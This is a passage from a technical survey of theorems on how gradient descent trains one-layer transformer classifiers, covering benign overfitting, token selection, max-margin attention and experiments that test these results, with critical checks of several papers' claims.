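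In the harmful regime, the theorem bounds the expected logistic loss from below by about 0.48 when no labels are flipped, and by a value that approaches 0.72 as the flip rate approaches one half. A classifier that always outputs 0.474 in the direction of the true label has exactly this loss, but it agrees with the Bayes classifier on every input and so has zero excess error. The bound therefore shows that the network is either underconfident or wrong, but not which. The same is true of the harmful case in Jiang and colleagues' theorem, which also bounds the loss and not the number of mistakes.

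Magen and colleagues bound the mistakes themselves. Their network is simpler, with an attention vector p and an output vector v:

f(x) = a₁⟨v, x₁⟩ + … + aₗ⟨v, xₗ⟩,

where the attention weights come from applying softmax to the scores ⟨p, x₁⟩, …, ⟨p, xₗ⟩. The vector p plays the part of a classification token's query. Both vectors start at zero, and gradient descent trains them together on the logistic loss. After only two steps, the network fits every training label, including the flipped ones, and still classifies almost all new inputs correctly.

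The first step from zero leaves p unchanged, as it did the attention matrices of Deora and colleagues. It moves v towards the positive class's signal and away from the negative class's, since most labels are correct, and adds a little of each example's noise tokens to v. The network now classifies the clean examples correctly and the flipped ones wrongly. The flipped examples therefore have steeper losses and dominate the second step, which increases the weight of their noise tokens in v and shifts their attention to those tokens. A new input does not contain the memorised noise, so the signal determines its predicted label.

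The error against the true labels is at most exp(−√n/2) plus a term that vanishes as the dimension grows. For n = 200, the first term is less than 0.1%. This bound holds only if the SNR is at least 6(l − 1)/√n and the dimension is at least of order n² log n divided by the square of the flip rate. With 200 examples and 5% flipped labels, this is 16 million, even without the logarithm and the constant. The step size must also fall within a range only 2% wide, although Magen and colleagues find in simulations that smaller steps give the same outcome more slowly.

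The theorem guarantees less about attention in clean examples than in flipped ones. With two tokens and the weakest permitted signal, the noise token in a flipped example receives at least 97% of the attention. In a clean example, the general bound guarantees the signal token only 2%. A refinement raises this to 50%, the same share as in a plain average. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that attention concentrates on the relevant token in clean examples, but the network can still predict well because v has already learned the signal.

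Magen and colleagues also show that a classifier can fit its training data yet generalize poorly when the signal is weak. For two tokens and an SNR below a small constant times 1/√n, they study the vectors p and v that give the largest margin on the training sample within fixed limits on their lengths. This solution fits every training label but misclassifies at least one in sixteen new inputs, even when the new labels contain no noise. The result does not directly concern gradient descent, but Magen and colleagues regard this solution as a rough model of long training with weight decay.

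### Overfitting through attention alone

In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, Sakamoto and Sato (2024) isolate the role of attention by fixing an output vector that points in the right direction for both classes and training only a merged query-key matrix and the classification token. They initialize both randomly and use the logistic loss. Each input contains a relevant token with a strong signal, pure noise tokens, and weakly relevant tokens with a faint signal. One of the weakly relevant tokens points to the wrong class.

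When n · SNR² is large, gradient descent reaches a point where the network fits the clean examples but not the flipped ones, and predicts new inputs well. When n · SNR² is small, the network eventually fits all the examples and still predicts well. In a flipped example, attention first moves away from the relevant token and later settles on the token that points to the wrong class. Attention alone can therefore fit a wrong label if the input contains a token that supports it.

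This result is compatible with that of Magen and colleagues, who find harmful overfitting when the signal is weak, because their model also has to learn the output vector, which then mostly memorises noise. Sakamoto and Sato give their network a good output vector from the start, so it only has to find the right token.

This takes longer when the signal is weaker. The time in the theorem contains the factor exp(1/(n · SNR²)), which is about 22,000 when n · SNR² = 0.1. The network fits the training sample much earlier, because each example's own noise affects its attention scores more strongly than the shared signal does. Only the signal helps on new inputs, and its attention score grows like n · SNR² times the logarithm of the training time. Sakamoto and Sato connect this delay to grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

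The proof also requires SNR² to be at least of order d^(−1/4). The benign case, where SNR² is well below 1/n, therefore requires the dimension d to exceed n⁴, which is 1.6 billion for 200 examples. If SNR² falls well below d^(−1/2), random overlaps between noise tokens outweigh the signal, and Sakamoto and Sato expect harmful overfitting.

### Learning which positions belong together

Sometimes the relevant information lies in the arrangement of the tokens. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) divides the l patches of an image into fixed groups of equal size, which are unknown to the learner. In each image, all the patches in one randomly chosen group contain the vector w if the label is 1, and −w if it is −1. Patches in the other groups occasionally contain w or −w at random, and these misleading patches outnumber the informative ones.

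Suppose an informative group has four patches and 16 misleading patches are scattered over the other groups. Adding up all the signs gives the wrong class about one time in six, if we count half of the ties as errors. Adding up the signs within each group first and then cubing the sums works much better, because the informative group contributes 4³ = 64 in the right direction, while a misleading patch alone in its group contributes only 1. Jelassi and colleagues prove that any model that applies a function to a single weighted sum of the inputs, without information about the groups, errs at least one time in eight.

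Their network can learn the groups because it has a trainable attention score for every pair of different positions. These scores do not depend on what the patches contain, and each position's score with itself is fixed. A polynomial activation follows the attention step. Gradient descent on the logistic loss trains the scores and a value vector together, starting from small random values.

The value vector first turns towards w. It cannot lower the loss much further while the attention is spread over all groups, so the scores between patches of the same group start to rise. Once they are high enough, the value vector grows again and the loss approaches zero. With a number of examples polynomial in the dimension, every patch ends up with its highest scores on its own group, and the misclassification probability tends to zero. Gradient descent from this initialization finds the groups even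 though some transformers solve the same task without grouping the patches correctly.

The learned groups reduce the number of examples needed for a related task that replaces w with a different vector. When the attention is fixed and only the value vector is retrained, a number of examples polynomial in log l is enough, while an algorithm that does not know the groups needs a number that grows like a power of l. The result is limited because the attention cannot respond to content. The network learns fixed connections between positions, much like those in the transformers of Kohler and Krzyżak, but here training creates them.

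In a simpler setting, the relevant token is always in the same position. In *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification*, Zhang, Meng and Cao (2025) divide the input variables into l groups of d Gaussian variables each, and make each group a token with a positional encoding. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the variables in one group. Gradient descent on the expected logistic loss trains a merged query-key matrix and a value vector, both initialized at zero, with the same step size.

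Although the initialization does not favour the relevant group, nearly all attention goes to it after enough steps. The value vector points almost exactly along the true weights, and the position codes affect only the attention. But the expected loss falls slowly. Reaching a small loss ε takes on the order of 1/(l³ε³) steps, so halving the loss takes eight times as many. A matching lower bound on the loss after this many steps shows that training really is this slow.

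This rate comes from inputs near the boundary between the classes. When the value vector has the right direction and length R, these inputs keep the expected loss at about a constant divided by R. The slope of the loss in R is then of order 1/R², so R grows like the cube root of the number of steps. Once the attention has settled, misclassification depends only on the direction of the value vector, so the error rate can be far lower than the loss.

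The label is the sign of a linear function of all d · l variables, so ordinary logistic regression could learn it without attention. Attention reduces the number of examples needed when the network moves to a new task with the same relevant group. Fine-tuning on n examples gives an error of order (d + l)/n, ignoring logarithms. For 50 groups of 20 variables, d + l is 70, while a linear classifier on all the inputs has 1,000 weights to estimate.

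The table lists what each of these analyses trains and where it starts.

| Work | Trained weights | Start | Loss | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Queries, keys, values, ReLU layer | Good initial model, random ReLU layer | Hinge | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Queries, keys, values | Small random values | Logistic | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, adversarial | Queries, keys, values | Small random values | Logistic, perturbed inputs | No |
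| Zhang and colleagues, label noise | Queries, keys, values | Random values | Logistic | Yes |
| Magen and colleagues | Attention vector, output vector | Zero | Logistic | Yes |
| Sakamoto and Sato | Query-key matrix, classification token | Random values, good fixed output vector | Logistic | Yes |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Position scores, value vector | Small random values | Logistic | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, group-sparse | Query-key matrix, value vector | Zero | Expected logistic | No |

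## What joint training of attention and output can and cannot learn

In several of the models with relevant and irrelevant tokens, a plain average of the tokens separates the classes, so the theorems about these models do not show that a classifier has to train its attention. The unknown-symbol task of Han and Ghoshdastidar does require training both attention and output, at least under squared loss and with a small network. They also found an order of training that works.

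### Recognising an unknown symbol

The learner has to detect an unknown symbol s in strings over an alphabet of d symbols. String lengths are random, with an average of d − 1 and no upper limit, and half of the strings contain s. A classification token attends to the symbols through one head. Let αᵢ be the attention score of symbol i, βᵢ its output weight and Cᵢ the number of times it occurs in the string. Symbol i then receives the share

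γᵢ = Cᵢ exp(αᵢ) / (C₁ exp(α₁) + … + C_d exp(α_d))

of the attention, and the network's output is

f = β₁γ₁ + … + β_dγ_d − 1.

Suppose β_s = 2 and all other output weights are zero. Then a string without s has output −1, and a string with s has output 2γ_s − 1, which is close to 1 if s receives almost all the attention. The loss, half the expected squared error, is at most ε if α_s exceeds every other score by at least ln(4d/ε²). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, a gap of ln(4000), about 8.3, is enough.

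With this gap, a single s among nine other symbols receives 99.8% of the attention, and the loss on that string is about 0.00001. But no finite gap works for every length. With this one, a single s among more than 4,000 other symbols receives less than half of the attention, so the model mislabels the string. Strings that long have a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁰, so they hardly affect the expected loss.

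The table shows what happens under different training plans. The target is the least favourable symbol s.

| What is trained | What limits the plan | Loss that can be reached |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Output weights fixed in advance | Above a positive constant |
| Output, one head | Attention fixed in advance | Above a positive constant |
| Output, up to order √d heads | Attention fixed, norm of output weights at most d^(1/4) | Above a positive constant |
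| Attention, then output | One attention step, from uniform attention | Above a positive constant |
| Output, then attention, then output | One step in each of the first two phases | Below any chosen ε |

Training only the attention fails because the attention scores do not affect the output on a string that repeats a single symbol j. That output is always βⱼ − 1, but the correct label is 1 if j is the target and −1 otherwise, and a fixed βⱼ cannot give both. By the theorem, the loss also stays above a constant that does not depend on the size of the alphabet.

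Fixed attention makes it hard to classify strings of different lengths. Under uniform attention, a single s gets 1/2 of the attention in a string of two symbols and 1/20 in a string of twenty. If the other output weights are zero and the bias is −1, no value of β_s gives an output of 1 for both strings. For example, β_s = 4 gives 1 for the short string and −0.8 for the long one, and β_s = 40 gives 19 and 1.

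However, β_s = 40 gives both strings the correct sign. With uniform attention and β_s = M, the network correctly labels every string shorter than M, so increasing M makes its misclassification probability arbitrarily small. Output training therefore fails only at reaching low squared loss, which penalises an output of 19 heavily even though the label is right. Logistic loss has no such penalty. Any finite sample of these strings is linearly separable after uniform averaging, so training the output weights alone would bring the logistic training loss to zero.

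The result for several heads has a similar limitation. For d = 10,000, it covers on the order of 100 heads, with output weights of norm at most 10. Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether the limit on the norm is necessary. The low-loss solutions they know of have a norm of at most 2, but the limit excludes classifiers that predict the correct sign through very large output weights.

### Why the output weights have to move first

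A gradient step changes the attention score αᵢ in proportion to the average over all strings of

(y − f) · γᵢ · (βᵢ − β̄),

where β̄ = β₁γ₁ + … + β_dγ_d is the attention-weighted average of the output weights. If all output weights are equal, the last factor is zero and the attention does not move. If they start at unequal values chosen without knowledge of s, the attention moves, but not reliably towards s. For d ≥ 9, Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that every choice of starting output weights and step size fails for some target, even if one then finds the best output weights for the new attention.

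The successful plan starts with all weights at zero. The output is then −1 for every string, which is already correct for strings without s, so only strings with s contribute to the first update to the output weights. These strings contain s more often than any other symbol, so for d = 10 and a step size of 1, β_s rises to 0.2 and every other output weight to about 0.09.

The attention step now raises α_s and lowers the other scores, because in a string that contains s, β_s is above the average β̄ and the other output weights are below it. Strings without s contribute nothing to the step, because their output weights are all equal. A single large step is therefore enough. For ε = 0.1, the theorem requires a step size above about 10,800.

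At this point the attention is right, but the output weights are still too small. The theorem limits the first step so that every βᵢ stays below 1, which makes f negative for all strings. The last phase trains the output weights with the attention fixed, which is a convex problem. About 295 steps are enough in the example.

A finite sample also suffices. The first two phases need on the order of d log d examples. The last phase needs on the order of (log d)/ε fresh examples and takes 72/ε steps. After training, the expected loss on new strings is at most ε with high probability. A prediction with the wrong sign has a loss of at least 1/2, so the misclassification probability is at most 2ε. The theorem controls approximation, generalisation and optimisation error together with only 2d weights, whereas Kohler and Krzyżak's result requires exponentially many transformers. But the theorem covers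 only one family of tasks, without label noise.

Han and Ghoshdastidar do not know whether this plan needs order d log d examples. A simpler method, which crosses out every symbol whose presence in a string disagrees with the label, needs far fewer because each example eliminates about a third of the remaining wrong symbols. For d = 50, there is at least a 95% chance that only s remains after 17 examples, while d log d is about 196. The transformer theorem is still of interest because it explains how gradient descent can find s.

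The three-phase plan also differs from ordinary training, which updates all the weights at every step. In simulations by Han and Ghoshdastidar, joint gradient descent learned in the same order, but their theorems do not cover joint training.

### Joint training on two words

*Training Dynamics of Transformers to Recognize Word Co-occurrence via Gradient Flow Analysis* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies joint training. A text has the label 1 if it contains two target words, such as "Bob" and "banana", and −1 otherwise. Every text also contains a common word, such as "the". Gradient flow on the logistic loss trains the query, key and value matrices and a linear layer, all from random starting values. Only the final signs that combine the linear layer's outputs stay fixed.

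At first the attention is nearly uniform, and the output is roughly the sum of one contribution per word. Suppose each target word contributes 2, the common word −3 and all others 0. A text with both target words then has an output of 1, a text with only one has −1, and a text with neither has −3. The network learns contributions of this kind so quickly that it labels all the training texts correctly before the attention has changed noticeably, though the loss is still large.

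In the next phase, attention and output change together. The target words attend more to each other and less to the common word, and both the training loss and the expected loss on new texts fall to nearly zero. Yang and colleagues prove that the losses of different training texts fall at almost the same rate, so no single text slows training on the rest.

The task does not require the attention changes that this theorem describes. The sums of contributions already separate the classes, so training could bring the logistic loss to zero even with the attention frozen at a plain average. The analysis also assumes that no irrelevant word occurs twice in the whole training sample, which for 1,000 texts of 100 words requires a vocabulary of nearly 100,000 words.

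### A task that a plain average cannot solve

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (Huang, Liang and Yang, 2025) studies a task where the attention does matter. A string of a's and b's has label 1 if the adjacent pairs ab and ba occur an even number of times in total, which happens exactly when the first and last symbols are equal. For example, "aabba" contains one ab and one ba, and it begins and ends with a, so its label is 1.

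With uniform attention, each symbol makes a fixed contribution that depends on its position. For strings of length two, this implies

f(aa) + f(bb) = f(ab) + f(ba).

Giving all four strings the correct sign would require the left side to be positive and the right side negative, which no output weights can achieve. Unlike in the occurrence task, larger output weights do not help.

The network has a merged query-key matrix and a merged output vector, both starting at zero, and the last symbol provides the query. Strings of length one always have the label 1, so the output weights for the first position start growing immediately. After t steps of size η, they have grown in proportion to ηt, while the weights for later positions and the differences in attention scores have grown only like (ηt)². As in the occurrence task, the attention gets no useful gradient until the output weights differ.

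The attention then shifts towards the first symbol if it equals the last one, and towards the second symbol if it does not. An output vector with weight 1 for the first position and −1 for the second gives every string the correct sign. But the theorem guarantees only that the favoured symbol receives more attention than 1/L, its share in a plain average over L symbols. If its lead over the other symbol is small, the output weights have to be large. For example, a lead of 0.01 requires weights of 100 and −100 to produce an output of size 1.

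After this first phase, the attention almost stops changing, while the output weights keep growing logarithmically. In the co-occurrence task, by contrast, most of the change in attention comes after the network has learned to label the training texts. In both tasks, the output weights change first at the very start of training.

The early halt results partly from the training schedule. Huang and colleagues multiply the attention's step size by a factor λ in the first phase and drop this factor afterwards. For strings of up to 20 symbols, λ must be on the order of 400. They argue that the schedule resembles a decaying learning rate or the optimiser Adam, but the theorem does not show that the attention would stop by itself under a constant step size.

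According to the abstract, the loss falls like 1/t, but the theorem proves only a rate of 1/√t, up to a time limit that grows with λ. The training set contains every string up to the maximum length, which is about two million strings for a length of 20. No new strings remain within that length, so the bound does not address generalisation.

### Reusing the classifier for parity

Huang and colleagues also use the trained classifier, without further training, to find the parity of the number of b's. At each step, it compares the first and last symbols, appends a if they are equal and b if they differ, and then drops the first symbol. For "abb", the first comparison gives b and the string becomes "bbb". The second gives a, which means the number of b's is even. A string of length L requires L − 1 comparisons.

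Errors can accumulate over these comparisons. A logistic loss of 0.01 allows up to 1.4% wrong answers, because the loss on each wrong answer is at least 0.69. Each step keeps uniformly random strings uniformly random, so the same rate applies at every step. For strings of length 20, up to 27% of the final answers could be wrong.

In another version, they trained the network on the intermediate comparisons with teacher forcing, which means always supplying the correct results of earlier steps. Training on these comparisons alone failed in their experiments because the gradient vanished. They therefore added the even-pairs task on shorter strings, and proved that training on the combined loss has the same two phases and the same rate.

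### Recovering a teacher network

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent*, treat a whole class of tasks at once. The labels come from a teacher network of the form

f*(X) = σ(V* X S*),

where the columns of X are l tokens with independent standard Gaussian entries, V* is a value matrix and σ is the identity, ReLU or a leaky version of ReLU. Each column of S* averages K fixed token positions. The class includes convolution with average pooling, as well as rules that depend on the token in one unknown position.

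The learner is a one-layer softmax transformer whose attention scores depend only on position. The attention and value matrices start at zero and train together with the same step size. The theorem covers regression with squared loss on an infinite sample, so it doesn't bound the misclassification probability or the effect of a finite sample.

Training only the value matrix would not be enough here. Suppose the target is linear and depends on one of 20 tokens. With uniform attention, the best value matrix explains only 1/20, or 5%, of the variance in the target. With trained attention, the network recovers both V* and S*, and the excess loss after T steps lies between two constant multiples of

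K l⁴/(ηT).

The matching lower bound means that the loss falls like 1/T and no faster. The loss can't fall faster because softmax gives every token some positive weight. The score gap between the right and wrong positions grows like half the logarithm of T, so the share of attention on the wrong positions falls like 1/√T. Squaring this error gives the 1/T rate for the loss.

The proof is manageable because three numbers describe the whole training process when σ is the identity. The value matrix is always a multiple of V*, and the attention matrix contains only one score for the right positions and one for the wrong ones.

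Training takes many steps because η must be at most of order l^(−5/2). For l = 20, a single output and K = 1, reaching an excess loss of 0.1 takes about 3 × 10⁹ steps, ignoring constant factors. The rate in T is still better than the T^(−1/3) of Zhang, Meng and Cao's group-sparse classifier, because with squared loss the value weights approach a finite target instead of growing without limit.

Zhang and colleagues also bound the loss on data from a different distribution. If the new inputs and labels have bounded second moments, the trained network's squared loss exceeds the teacher's by at most ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε². This holds even if the new labels are unrelated to the teacher, but in that case the teacher may predict badly, and the bound guarantees only that the transformer does hardly any worse.

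These theorems all concern a single attention layer. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, the layers in earlier analyses of several softmax layers were trained one at a time.

### The direction of the attention weights

When a network can fit its training data perfectly, the logistic loss often keeps falling as the weights grow, without reaching a minimum. The weights then have no finite limit, but their direction may have one. Tarzanagh and colleagues use a smallest-norm solution to describe this limiting direction for the attention weights, mostly with the output vector u held fixed.

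They score each token x by y⟨u, x⟩, its contribution towards the correct label y. The loss is lowest if all attention goes to the token with the highest score, called the optimal token. As training continues, the merged query-key matrix W can approach the direction of the solution to the following problem:

minimise ‖W‖ subject to ⟨x_opt − xⱼ, Wq⟩ ≥ 1,

for every training input and every token xⱼ other than the optimal one, where q is the token that provides the query. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes with the largest possible margin. This one separates the optimal token from the other tokens in each input.

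For example, suppose an input has two tokens that differ by x_opt − x₂ = (0, 2), and let q = (1, 0). The smallest suitable W has a single nonzero entry, 0.5, and gives a score difference of 1. The optimal token then receives 73% of the attention. Multiplying W by 10 keeps its direction and raises this share to 99.995%.

The margin matters because the loss on an input shrinks exponentially as its score difference grows. Inputs with small differences therefore dominate the gradient, and training increases the smallest differences most.

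Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, point out that this convergence guarantee is local and gives no rate. It requires a suitable starting direction, and gradient descent can settle on different tokens from other starts. They prove convergence from every starting direction if the starting weights are small, the tokens are nearly orthogonal and all non-optimal tokens in an input have the same score.

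Near-orthogonality requires high dimension. In the Gaussian example, the token dimension must be of order n²l² for n inputs of l tokens each, or 10⁶ for 100 inputs of ten tokens. For these values, the optimal token's norm must also be at least about as large as a noise token's.

The paper uses normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that the steps do not shrink as the loss approaches zero. After t steps, the cosine of the angle between W and the max-margin solution is at least 1 − C/t^(3/4), for a constant C. The paper also states that the distance between the two directions falls like t^(−3/4), but the cosine bound gives only t^(−3/8), because the squared distance between unit vectors is 2(1 − cosine). At t = 10,000, t^(−3/4) is 0.001 and t^(−3/8) is about 0.03.

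### What remains true when the output also trains

When the output vector is also trained, the tokens' scores change during training, so the optimal token is no longer fixed in advance. For one data model with Gaussian tokens, Vasudeva and colleagues show that the gap between the optimal token's score and the others keeps growing, so the attention still selects that token. The attention matrix and the output vector both converge to max-margin directions, and the output vector's direction separates the two classes by their optimal tokens.

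The proven rate for the attention is much slower, with a distance of order 1/log t, or about 0.07 at a million steps. The slowdown comes from an extra factor of 1/(t + 1) in the step size, which the proof needs because the joint loss is less smooth. Joint training with larger steps could be faster. For the training loss, the paper gives a rate of exp(t^(1/3)), which would grow with t, so the exponent is probably missing a minus sign.

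In the even-pairs task, only the max-margin result for the output vector has a counterpart. The attention stays near the pattern it reached early, and the output vector turns towards the max-margin separator for that pattern. The theorem of Huang and colleagues guarantees only approximate alignment. As the output vector grows, their lower bound on the cosine approaches 1 − 1/(72‖u*‖²), where u* is the shortest vector that gives every string an output of at least 1 in the right direction. Since ‖u*‖ is at least 1, the cosine is eventually at least about 0.986.

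Token selection and margin maximisation can therefore still occur under joint training, but so far this has been proved only for a special data model. For a general task, we cannot tell from the theorems which tokens a jointly trained network will select.

### A claimed failure on majority votes

*Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) claims that gradient descent cannot learn a majority vote over a hidden set of bits. The input is a string of d random bits, each 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of the sum over k hidden bits, where k is proportional to d. The claim covers any differentiable model, including transformers, trained with squared loss, if its gradients are bounded by a power of d. The paper states that with enough examples and a number of gradient queries polynomial in d, the expected squared error stays close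 to 1, the error of a network that always outputs 0. It states the same result for exponentially many examples.

In this theorem, the learner gets its gradients from an oracle, which compares the gradient for the true hidden set with the average gradient over all possible sets. If the two differ by at least a threshold ε, the oracle returns the average, which contains no information about the true set. This substitution would be a fair approximation if the two differed by less than ε, but the oracle as defined withholds exactly the informative gradients, which ordinary training does not do.

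The claim is also false as stated. Let k = d/2, and let the model output half the sign of the sum of all d bits, without any training. For large d, this sign agrees with the hidden majority about 75% of the time, because the two sums share half of their bits. The squared error is

0.75 · (1/2)² + 0.25 · (3/2)² = 0.75,

well below the supposed minimum of nearly 1.

The mistake is in the bound on how much the gradient varies between hidden sets, where the proof treats the majority votes of two different sets as uncorrelated. Two random sets of d/2 bits typically share about d/4 bits, so their majority votes have a correlation of about 1/3. Chen and colleagues adapted the argument from Kim and Suzuki's proof for parity, where the labels for two different sets are uncorrelated.

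Gradients quickly reveal the hidden majority set. For k = 50, the average of the label times a relevant bit is about 0.11, compared with 0 for an irrelevant bit. With 10,000 examples, the random error in each average is about 0.01. For a linear model that starts at zero, the first gradient step on the squared loss consists of exactly these averages. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary training, short or long, to fail on this task.

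### Hidden conjunctions and intermediate hints

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study the AND and OR of k hidden bits in *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions*, where k is again proportional to d and each bit is 0 or 1. Their network is a single softmax head with no trainable output layer, and its attention weights do not depend on the input. The goal is to identify the hidden bits, which is harder than predicting the label. They state that no learner can identify these bits from inputs and labels alone, even with exponentially many examples.

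For AND, the claimed failure has little bearing on classification. With k = 50, all the hidden bits are 1 in about one string in 10¹⁵, so a classifier that always answers 0 is almost never wrong. Until a positive example appears, the labels provide almost no information about the hidden bits. Each positive example then rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant bits. With about 10 · 2^k examples, a learner could find the hidden set for d = 100, so the claimed failure can hold only for smaller samples.

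Hu and colleagues prove that one gradient step is enough with teacher forcing, which adds the products of k/2 pairs of hidden bits to the training data. Each product is correlated with its own two bits and no others, so the first gradient points to those two bits. For any constant ε > 0, on the order of d^ε examples give an error of at most order d^(−ε/8). For ε = 1 and d = 1,000, this bound is 0.42, ignoring constant factors, so the guarantee becomes strong only for very long strings.

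The comparison therefore shows that the hints help find the hidden bits. It does not show that a network with a trained output layer would misclassify strings without hints, and it does not cover long joint training of attention and output. The negative theorems of Han and Ghoshdastidar do not cover such training either, since each freezes one part or allows the attention only a single step. A more serious obstacle for long training is that learning the parity of many hidden bits takes exponential resources.

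## Experiments that test the theorems

Many of the papers that prove these theorems also report experiments. Some experiments test a scaling law by generating data from the distribution the theorem assumes, varying one quantity, and checking whether the outcome changes at the predicted rate. This can show whether a bound is close to the truth, or whether a law still holds in dimensions far smaller than the proof requires. Because the data is synthetic, these tests cannot show whether real film reviews or photographs follow the assumed distribution. Other experiments train a larger network on real data and check whether the results change in the direction the theorem suggests. These are closer to practice, but many other explanations would predict the same direction.

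### Practical classifiers on language tasks

Gurevych and colleagues compared three practical text classifiers. The first applies logistic regression to counts of short word sequences, and its results come from earlier work. The second is a convolutional network that reads single characters. The third is BERT, a 12-block transformer encoder pretrained on 3.3 billion words. They gave BERT only the first 128 tokens of each text and trained only its last two blocks and a new output layer. The table gives the share of test texts that each classifier mislabelled.

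| Classifier | Yelp reviews, 2 classes | Yelp reviews, 5 classes | DBpedia articles, 14 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence counts | 4.56% | 45.20% | 1.31% |
| Character network | 4.96% | 39.25% | 1.78% |
| BERT | 2.92% | 32.94% | 0.75% |

None of the three models in the table is the least-squares classifier of their theorem, which they never ran, so the table does not measure a gap between theory and practice. They list the position code and the learning method, above all the lack of pretraining, as the differences from BERT. They also write that BERT's architecture corresponds exactly to their encoder, but BERT uses softmax attention and their encoder uses hard-maximum attention.

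The experiments show how loose the theorem's bound is. BERT's total error on the two-class task is 2.92%, so its excess error is at most about 3 percentage points, but the bound is vacuous at realistic sample sizes unless its unknown constant is very small.

### Sample size and the share of relevant tokens

Li and colleagues tested their sample-size law on synthetic data with five perpendicular patterns in ten dimensions. For each share α of relevant tokens and each sample size, they trained 20 networks and counted a run as successful if the test loss fell below 0.001. As predicted, the number of examples needed for success grew almost linearly in 1/α², and almost linearly in 1/α⁴ when they froze the query and key matrices. The number of training steps was proportional to 1/α, also as predicted.

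They also varied the error in the initial value vectors, and 1/√n fell linearly with this error, which again matches the theorem. They report a similar result for noise in the tokens but do not plot it.

The test of the relevant share covers only a short range. Half of the 100 tokens always had irrelevant patterns, so the relevant tokens could win the majority vote only if their share was between 0.25 and 0.5. Raising that share also lowered the share of confusion tokens. Going from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the confusion tokens from 20 to 10 and tripled the winning pattern's lead from 10 tokens to 30. This larger lead may therefore explain some of the reduction in the number of examples needed.

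Every input in a given experiment also had the same mix of patterns, so either all the votes were nearly tied or none were. The experiments therefore do not test the doubtful part of the theorem, which guarantees zero loss when only the average shares are favourable.

In a separate run with 50% relevant and 5% confusion tokens, the average attention on relevant tokens rose to nearly 1. Confusion tokens limit this average to about 91%, so the run had too few confusion tokens to show how attention behaves when they are common.

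Li and colleagues pasted CIFAR-10 images onto photographs of plants, covering about 66% of the area, and trained a vision transformer with five blocks and four heads per block on the combined images. Removing background tokens improved test accuracy on 10,000 images and reduced the number of training images needed to reach 77.5%. In another task, 90% of the birds but only 10% of the aeroplanes in the training data had a plant background. Removing background tokens also helped there, and a network pretrained on 100 classes did better than one pretrained on eight.

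These results are in the direction the theorem predicts, but they don't test the exponent. Almost any account of image classification would also predict that removing a misleading background helps.

### Where overfitting becomes harmful

Jiang and colleagues trained their one-layer network on 2 to 20 synthetic examples of 16 tokens each, until the training loss reached 0.01. They varied the SNR from 0.16 to 15.6 and drew a heat map of the loss on 100 test examples. The boundary between test losses above and below 0.2 almost followed the curve n · SNR² = 1,000.

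The theorem predicts the shape of this curve but not the number 1,000. The experiment also tests that shape over a narrow range. The visible part of the curve runs from an SNR of 7.1 at 20 examples to the map's highest SNR at about four examples, so the SNR changes by a factor of only 2.2.

The number 1,000 looks far from the "constant order" in the theorem, but most of the difference comes from the definition of SNR. Jiang and colleagues divide the signal's length by that of a typical noise token, which is 6.4 here. One noise token in each input is 20 times as strong, with a length of about 128. Measured against that token, the boundary is at

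n · (signal length/128)² = 1,000/20² = 2.5.

The proof of benign overfitting requires the same quantity to exceed 60 · 16² = 15,360. The observed boundary is therefore of the order the theorem's statement suggests, but the constant in the proof is about 6,000 times too large.

The experiment also supports the law outside the proven conditions, since each simulated token was a vector of only 1,024 numbers, far fewer than the theorem requires.

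Jiang and colleagues also trained a larger transformer, with two attention layers of four heads each, on handwritten digits with noise added to their borders. The test loss fell as the number of images rose from 3,000 to 8,400 and as the SNR rose from 0.2 to 2. They did not draw a predicted boundary for these data, so the experiment illustrates the law but does not test it.

Zhang and colleagues, who added wrong labels to the two-token signal model, repeated the heat maps with label-flip rates of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 20%. They varied the signal's length from 1 to 100 and the number of training examples from 2 to 20, with the noise variance fixed at 4. They trained to a target loss of 0.01 and averaged the results over 20 runs. The boundary kept the form n · SNR² = C at every flip rate, but C was larger at higher rates. They conclude that label noise does not affect the boundary, but the change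 in C shows that it moves the boundary without changing its shape.

At the lower flip rates, the samples contained almost no label noise. With 20 examples per run and a flip rate of 0.1%, all 20 runs together contained 0.4 wrong labels on average. Only the maps for 10% and 20% provide a useful test of the effect of wrong labels, because 20 examples then contained an average of two and four wrong labels, respectively.

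The test loss also rose with the flip rate, but this can happen without the classifier getting worse. If the test labels are flipped at the same rate, the lowest possible logistic loss at a 20% flip rate is 0.50, even for a network that has learned the true rule. Zhang and colleagues write that the test loss increases with sample size and SNR, which contradicts their theorem and is probably a slip.

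### Width scaling near the random start

Arda and colleagues generated regression labels from a target function (the teacher) built from 8,192 random heads to satisfy their assumption. They trained networks with 8 to 256 heads on 5,000 sequences of 16 tokens, using projected gradient descent and ten random starts for each size. They measured the error of the linear approximation, the error of copying the teacher with finitely many heads, and the lowest training loss. All three fell roughly as 1/√H, where H is the number of heads, or by a factor of about 5.7 over the whole range.

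One would expect this rate from the proof for the first two errors, but the result for the training loss is more puzzling. The reference network in the proof has an output error of order 1/√H, so its squared loss is of order 1/H. The training loss falls only like 1/√H, which suggests that gradient descent had not yet matched the reference network.

Every run had 4,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't test the predicted 1/√t decrease as the number of steps t grows. The projection radius also equalled the teacher's limit on the weight shifts, which a practitioner would not know.

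Arda and colleagues then dropped the projection and compared a 64-head transformer with a recurrent network on a forecasting task. Each value in a series was 0.9 times the value L places earlier, plus noise. As L grew, the recurrent network's gradients became larger and more variable and its validation loss rose, while the transformer's loss stayed roughly constant over 20 random starts. Unlike the recurrent network, the transformer needed memory in proportion to L.

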